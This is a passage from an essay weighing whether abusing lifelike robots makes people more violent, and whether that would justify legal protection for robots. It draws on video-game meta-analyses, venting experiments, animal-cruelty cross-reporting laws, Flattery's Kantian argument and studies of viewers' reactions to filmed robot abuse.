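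Researchers have also tested whether the way children talk to machines carries over to people. When voice assistants became common, some parents worried that giving orders to a speaker would make their children rude, and Amazon and Google added optional features to encourage "please" and "thank you". In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker and colleagues (2021) taught children a made-up word that made a slow-talking on-screen character speed up. Many children then tried the word on a parent, often playfully, but few used it with a researcher. Sweeney takes the study as possible evidence that children keep conversations with machines and people separate. The study involved a harmless, newly learned habit, so it is weak evidence about the effects of kicking a robot dog for years.

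### Violent video games

Violent video games are the nearest comparison that researchers have tested thoroughly. Players repeatedly hurt lifelike figures that show signs of pain, knowing that the figures feel nothing. Many studies have followed young players over time to see whether they become more aggressive.

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants. Young people who played violent games more were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial aggression. The standardized effect was about 0.11, or 0.08 with further adjustments, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

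Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, combined 28 studies and found a correlation of about 0.06. If half of all young people were heavier players and half were more aggressive, a correlation that small would put 53% of the heavier players in the more aggressive half, compared with 47% of the lighter players.

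The two teams therefore disagree mainly about what the effect means, and less about its size. Prescott and colleagues see a small but real increase in aggression. Drummond and colleagues think an effect this small could easily come from flaws in the studies, and they found smaller effects in the better-designed ones. Even if Prescott and colleagues are right, the increase is mostly in things like hitting and fighting at school, and serious violent crime is much rarer.

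Sweeney even suggests that games may do good, citing research in which adolescents who played computer games, including violent ones, were closer to their families, liked school more and had better mental health. She rightly warns against inferring causation from the association between games and shootings, and the same caution applies to this correlation. Well-adjusted teenagers may simply have more time and money for games.

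If abusing robots affected people the way playing violent games does, premise 2 would be false, or true only in a very weak form. Abusing a physical robot might have a stronger effect, because the person uses the same movements that would hurt a living thing instead of pressing buttons on a controller. The robot's physical presence might also matter. Bartneck and Keijsers describe a meta-analysis which found that people generally react more strongly to robots that are physically present, although they also cite studies that found no difference.

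A stronger reaction could also make people hold back. In an earlier experiment by Keijsers and colleagues, participants punished a physical robot less severely than a virtual copy of it. Giving a robot a body might therefore make abuse less common but each act more harmful to the abuser. The people who still abused the robot would tend to be those with the weakest inhibitions, who may also have the least sympathy to lose.

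### Robots as a harmless outlet

Some people expect robot abuse to have the opposite effect. Sweeney suggests that damaging robots might be a safe way to release aggression or to learn about one's own aggressive feelings. She points out that children playing a skateboarding game will fling the skateboarder at a wall because they find it hilarious. She cites no experiment in which hitting a robot made anyone calmer or gentler.

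Experiments give little support to the idea that venting anger reduces aggression. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman angered 600 students by having someone insult an essay they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. When the students could later blast the person with loud noise, those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive. Those who had thought about the person while punching were the angriest.

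Hitting a robot that screams is presumably closer to hitting a punching bag while picturing someone's face than to hitting one for exercise. But Bushman's experiment measured only what people did a few minutes after an insult. It doesn't show whether someone who would otherwise hit a real dog every evening might hit a robot dog instead, and nobody seems to have tested that.

Sweeney's suggestion also fits poorly with her other arguments. If fighting a robot feels like fighting a standard lamp, it is unclear why doing so would relieve an urge to hurt someone. A robot lifelike enough to satisfy that urge would also be the most likely to desensitize its owner.

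### A possible cost of treating robots as alive

Experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill suggest that encouraging people to see robots as alive, as a precaution against carry-over, could backfire. In *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2025), they report that people who saw AI as having humanlike social and emotional abilities went on to see actual humans as less human and became more willing to treat them badly. Kim and McGill think that people who come to see machines and humans as similar also start to see humans as more like machines.

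Their experiments did not involve robot abuse, and being more willing to accept poor treatment of people is very different from being violent. But the effect conflicts with the common hope that sympathy for lifelike machines will extend to people. Parents who want a child to stop kicking a robot dog may therefore do better to forbid the kicking than to say that the robot can feel it.

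## Would the argument justify restricting robot abuse?

Darling has cited existing law to support her argument. In an interview two years after the Geneva workshop (Lalji, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*), she said that most states have laws under which animal abuse in a household with children "automatically triggers a child-abuse investigation".

### What the reporting laws require

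Most states have no such law. The National Link Coalition's *Cross Reporting by Reporter* (2024) lists 11 states, plus the District of Columbia, where animal control officers must report suspected child abuse. That duty doesn't apply when an officer finds a starved dog but no sign of harm to a child. The list mentions only Connecticut and Ohio as states where officers pass on suspected animal abuse so that a child-welfare agency can compare it with its case files. The Animal Legal & Historical Center counted only 12 states, plus the District, with laws that require or permit reporting between child protection and animal protection staff.

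Even Connecticut's statute doesn't require the child-welfare department to open a new case when someone reports animal cruelty. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Cross Reporting of Child Abuse and Animal Cruelty* (2014) gives animal control officers 48 hours to report suspected cruelty to the Commissioner of Agriculture, who forwards the reports to the department every month. The department then has a week to check whether any address matches an open child protection case. If one does and the family is receiving services, the family's social worker gets the information.

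In practice the department may go further. According to the Connecticut Department of Agriculture's *Lt. Governor, State Officials Highlight DCF & DoAg Partnership* (2024), child-welfare staff assess the cruelty reports and can investigate. They received more than 90 in 2023, and 17% of reports met the standard for investigating abuse or neglect. The press release presents this as evidence of the link, but it gives no figure for similar households with no reported cruelty.

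### What a warning sign would justify

A reporting law can be useful even if cruelty to animals is only a marker of violence, but a ban can prevent later violence only if the cruelty causes it. In the hypothetical population described earlier, stopping the cruelty left just as many people violent. The Connecticut press release quotes a campaigner who calls animal cruelty "a gateway crime to human violence", but the state's reporting scheme would make just as much sense if cruelty were only a marker.

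If robot abuse were only a warning sign, it might justify asking a few questions, but the case for routine inquiries would be weak. Nobody knows how much more common child abuse is in homes where someone abuses a robot. Suppose it occurs in 2% of homes with a social robot and in 6% of those where someone abuses the robot. The risk would be three times as high, but 94 of every 100 inquiries would still find no child abuse. An officer who investigates animal cruelty may at least rescue the animal, while investigating robot abuse helps nobody unless a person or an animal is also in danger.

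False alarms also do harm. Bishop (2021), in *Overview of Cross-Reporting Laws for Child Abuse and Animal Abuse*, supports reporting between agencies but warns that it can lead to false accusations, which people from minority groups may be more likely to face. A ban could even make the warning sign less useful, since people who feared prosecution would abuse their robots in private.

### The Kantian case for robot rights

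The philosopher Tobias Flattery gives a more careful version of Darling's argument in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. He starts from the claim that people who regularly mistreat robots that look and act sentient become more likely to mistreat humans. Since people ought to avoid whatever has that effect, they ought not to mistreat such robots. This version uses the claim about animals as supporting evidence rather than as a premise.

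Flattery's reply to the objection that people know robots feel nothing is that they react to lifelike behaviour anyway. A 2015 Boston Dynamics video upset many viewers by showing an employee kicking the company's robot dog, Spot, which scrambled to regain its balance. Flattery thinks that people who keep suppressing such reactions may become desensitized to human pain too.

He adds that repeated cruelty might entrench a trait such as a lack of empathy, so cruelty could be both a marker and a cause. But he says he knows of no study showing that mistreating robots makes people treat humans worse.

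Flattery uses "rights" to mean any protection a community gives, including informal norms. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel object that indirect arguments of this kind protect robots only for people's sake. Flattery replies that this is not a flaw in an argument that assumes robots feel nothing. His broad definition matters more for premise 3, because someone could accept his whole argument and want only an informal norm against robot abuse, not a law.

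### Liberty, property and definitions

Sweeney objects to a statute restricting robot abuse on the basis of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. She accepts that indirect harm can count, as it does in laws against public indecency, but she wants a plausible case that the harm is significant. Distaste is not enough, since a liberal society lets adults have heavy tattoos even though many people dislike them. She adds that restricting someone's freedom is itself a kind of harm.

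Proof that robot abuse has some effect on violence might not satisfy her either. Flattery considers the objection that the same reasoning would justify banning people from drinking more than a glass or two, or from working in stressful jobs such as policing, since these also make people more likely to treat others badly. He answers that his argument covers only very lifelike robots and that every indirect argument faces this problem. His answer leaves open how large an effect would justify a ban. Alcohol contributes to a great deal of violence, yet most countries let adults drink and punish specific dangers such as drunk driving. A legislature that banned robot abuse over a much smaller effect would treat robot owners more strictly than drinkers.

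Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher whom Flattery quotes, proposes a much lower threshold. She thinks ethical laws should require respect for a thing without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise treat one another worse, a test that would rule out almost every pastime.

Property law already covers much of the abuse that happens in public. Whoever dismembered hitchBOT, a robot that its makers sent hitchhiking across several countries, destroyed someone else's property. A new law would mainly affect what owners do to their own robots. Flattery points out that people may smash their own car windows but not their neighbours', whereas a robot protection law would bind owners too, as cruelty laws do. Cruelty laws restrict dog owners because dogs can suffer, but a robot law would restrict owners because of a possible risk to third parties, and the police would often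 have to look inside private homes to enforce it. The legal scholar Kamil Mamak, who is concerned about violence against robots in public, opposes banning it in private.

Legislators would also struggle to define which machines and acts the law covers. Flattery starts from a technical standard that arguably counts a washing machine as a robot, then relies on examples to show which robots he means. Mistreatment is even harder to define, because the same act can be done for different reasons. The employee who kicked Spot was demonstrating how well it kept its balance, but a sadist could kick it the same way. In a case about a dog, a court can ask whether the animal suffered and whether there was a good reason for it. Since a robot doesn't suffer, the court would have to judge how the act looked or why the person did it.

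Sweeney's worry that robot rights would hold back social care is less convincing. She mentions PARO, a robotic baby seal that keeps dementia patients company. Animal cruelty laws have not kept therapy dogs out of nursing homes, and a rule against beating PARO would still let patients stroke it. But a badly written rule could make a confused patient an offender for hitting it.

### Children, bystanders and measures short of law

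Robot abuse may also upset people who see it. Sweeney replies that millions of people, including children, watch boxing, and that a ban on disturbing sights would have to cover violent sports too. But boxers agree to fight and their audience chooses to watch, while a child in a park doesn't choose to see someone torture a robot. Sweeney also notes that a person who keeps swearing loudly near children may be charged with disturbing the peace. A narrow rule against realistic public displays of robot torture could have the same basis. It wouldn't require evidence that robot abuse leads to violence against people, but it also wouldn't restrict what owners do at home.

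Sweeney expects onlookers' distress to fade soon, but that may not be true of young children. David Levy, who argued for robot rights in 2009, feared that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it will conclude that it is acceptable to treat people that way too. Sweeney compares this to a parent thumping a crashed laptop, though a laptop doesn't cry out. Neither has evidence about what children learn from watching a parent hit a robot.

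That uncertainty matters less to a parent than to a legislature. Sweeney remarks that teaching a child to destroy teddies in sacrificial ceremonies is legal but not good parenting. A parent who only suspects that kicking a robot dog leads to something worse loses almost nothing by stopping the child, whereas a criminal law would punish strangers on the same suspicion. Employers can also forbid staff to abuse company robots or chatbots under their ordinary rules on equipment and conduct, without first showing that the abuse leads to anything worse.

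Flattery thinks that supporters of the Kantian argument should prefer changing how robots are designed to protecting them by law. If lifelike robots create the risk, a law protecting them would leave the source of that risk in place. He therefore proposes that designers make robots seem as little sentient as possible, other things being equal. A clear panel that exposes the circuits would not be enough, because the robot would still behave as if it were alive.

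*Flattery* allows exceptions where a lifelike robot does enough good, as in healthcare. *The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022) describes such benefits as NAO robots helping autistic children make eye contact and a robotic seal getting nursing home residents talking. Darling's own interest in using robots to encourage empathy also depends on people responding to them as if they were alive.

### Character and shared sentiment

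Some philosophers object to robot abuse without claiming that it leads to violence. Robert Sparrow argued in 2017 that raping a realistic female robot would show a serious defect of character, whether or not it affected how often men rape women. In *Sympathy for Dolores* (2019), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Anco Peeters and William McDonald argue that people respond to social robots almost as they do to other people, so the way they treat robots can form lasting emotional habits and corrupt their character.

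These arguments give people a reason not to abuse robots, but they support a ban less strongly. If the abuse only expresses a bad character, a ban would punish people for a vice, and states generally don't punish vices such as spite and cowardice unless they lead to harm. If the abuse forms a bad character, the argument again depends on a causal claim. Researchers would still have to test that claim, though it might be easier to test because it concerns habits of feeling rather than assaults.

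The other possible ground is shared sentiment, which corresponds to Darling's argument from attachment. In the passage of her paper that appears in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), she begins by assuming that society wants to protect animals out of attachment and "regardless of their capacities". That assumption is doubtful. Flattery observes that animal protection laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient, citing the American act of 1966 and the British one of 2006. Attachment may explain why some species get more protection than others, but both statutes would lose much of their point if animals felt nothing.

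Legislators sometimes protect people's feelings about things that cannot suffer. Desecrating a corpse is a crime in many countries, for example. But the dead leave relatives behind, and respect for the dead is nearly universal, while people disagree much more about robots.

### Reactions to filmed robot abuse

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people kicked and shoved either a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid made by the company Unitree. Viewers rated the spider as the least humanlike, and its abuse made them the least angry, with an average anger rating of 3.04, compared with 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Software that analyzed their faces through webcams detected the most anger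 at the abuse of the two-legged robot, which they also found the eeriest.

The viewers' reasoning also differed. Those who saw the spider mostly discussed machines and property, and one thought that breaking its legs was excellent training in coping with damage. Many of them thought property law was enough. Those who saw the other two robots were more likely to condemn the people in the video as bullies, and some wanted protections like those for animals, or wanted manufacturers, owners and government to share responsibility.

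Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) appear to have reanalysed the responses of the same 201 people by moral outlook in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*. Of the 68 who leaned towards loyalty, authority and tradition and had seen one of the two more humanlike robots, about 40% supported some legal protection and 60% opposed it. Viewers who leaned more towards care and fairness often said that protection should wait until robots became sentient, which is a different argument from Darling's.

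Human likeness may not explain all these differences, because the abuse also differed. People laughed as they kicked the two more humanlike robots, while dismantling the spider could look like an engineering test. Bartneck and Keijsers's experiment avoided this problem.

The viewers' anger, whatever caused it, is not evidence of harm. Some viewers saw the abuse as a marker, thinking that a person who mistreats a robot would probably want to mistreat people, and others saw it as a cause, thinking that mistreating robots would lead to mistreating people. A 35-second clip could not show them which view was right or how the abuse affected the abusers. The researchers also did not check whether the viewers' distress lasted, which Sweeney doubts.

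Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommend protection beyond property law for robots with clear human features. They also advise designers to give such features to robots that work where abuse is likely, so that others will want to protect them. This might well reduce the damage to robots, but anyone who still attacked one would be doing something that looked more like hurting a person. Flattery's principle therefore implies that designers should leave human features off these robots.

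### What has been adopted

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of voluntary principles, states that new technologies should not "encourage cruel behaviour towards robots" that look and act like humans or animals. This principle would count against selling a robot that rewards its owner for beating it, but it doesn't forbid owners from beating their robots.

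As of December 2026, no law or bill appears to protect robots from abuse except as property. Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, but no rule against mistreating robots seems to have followed. Ozturk compared German, Italian and Irish law and concluded that all three overlook the autonomy and social abilities that set social robots apart from other artefacts. Someone in those countries would most likely be liable for property damage if they attacked another person's Pleo with a hatchet, but not if they attacked their own.
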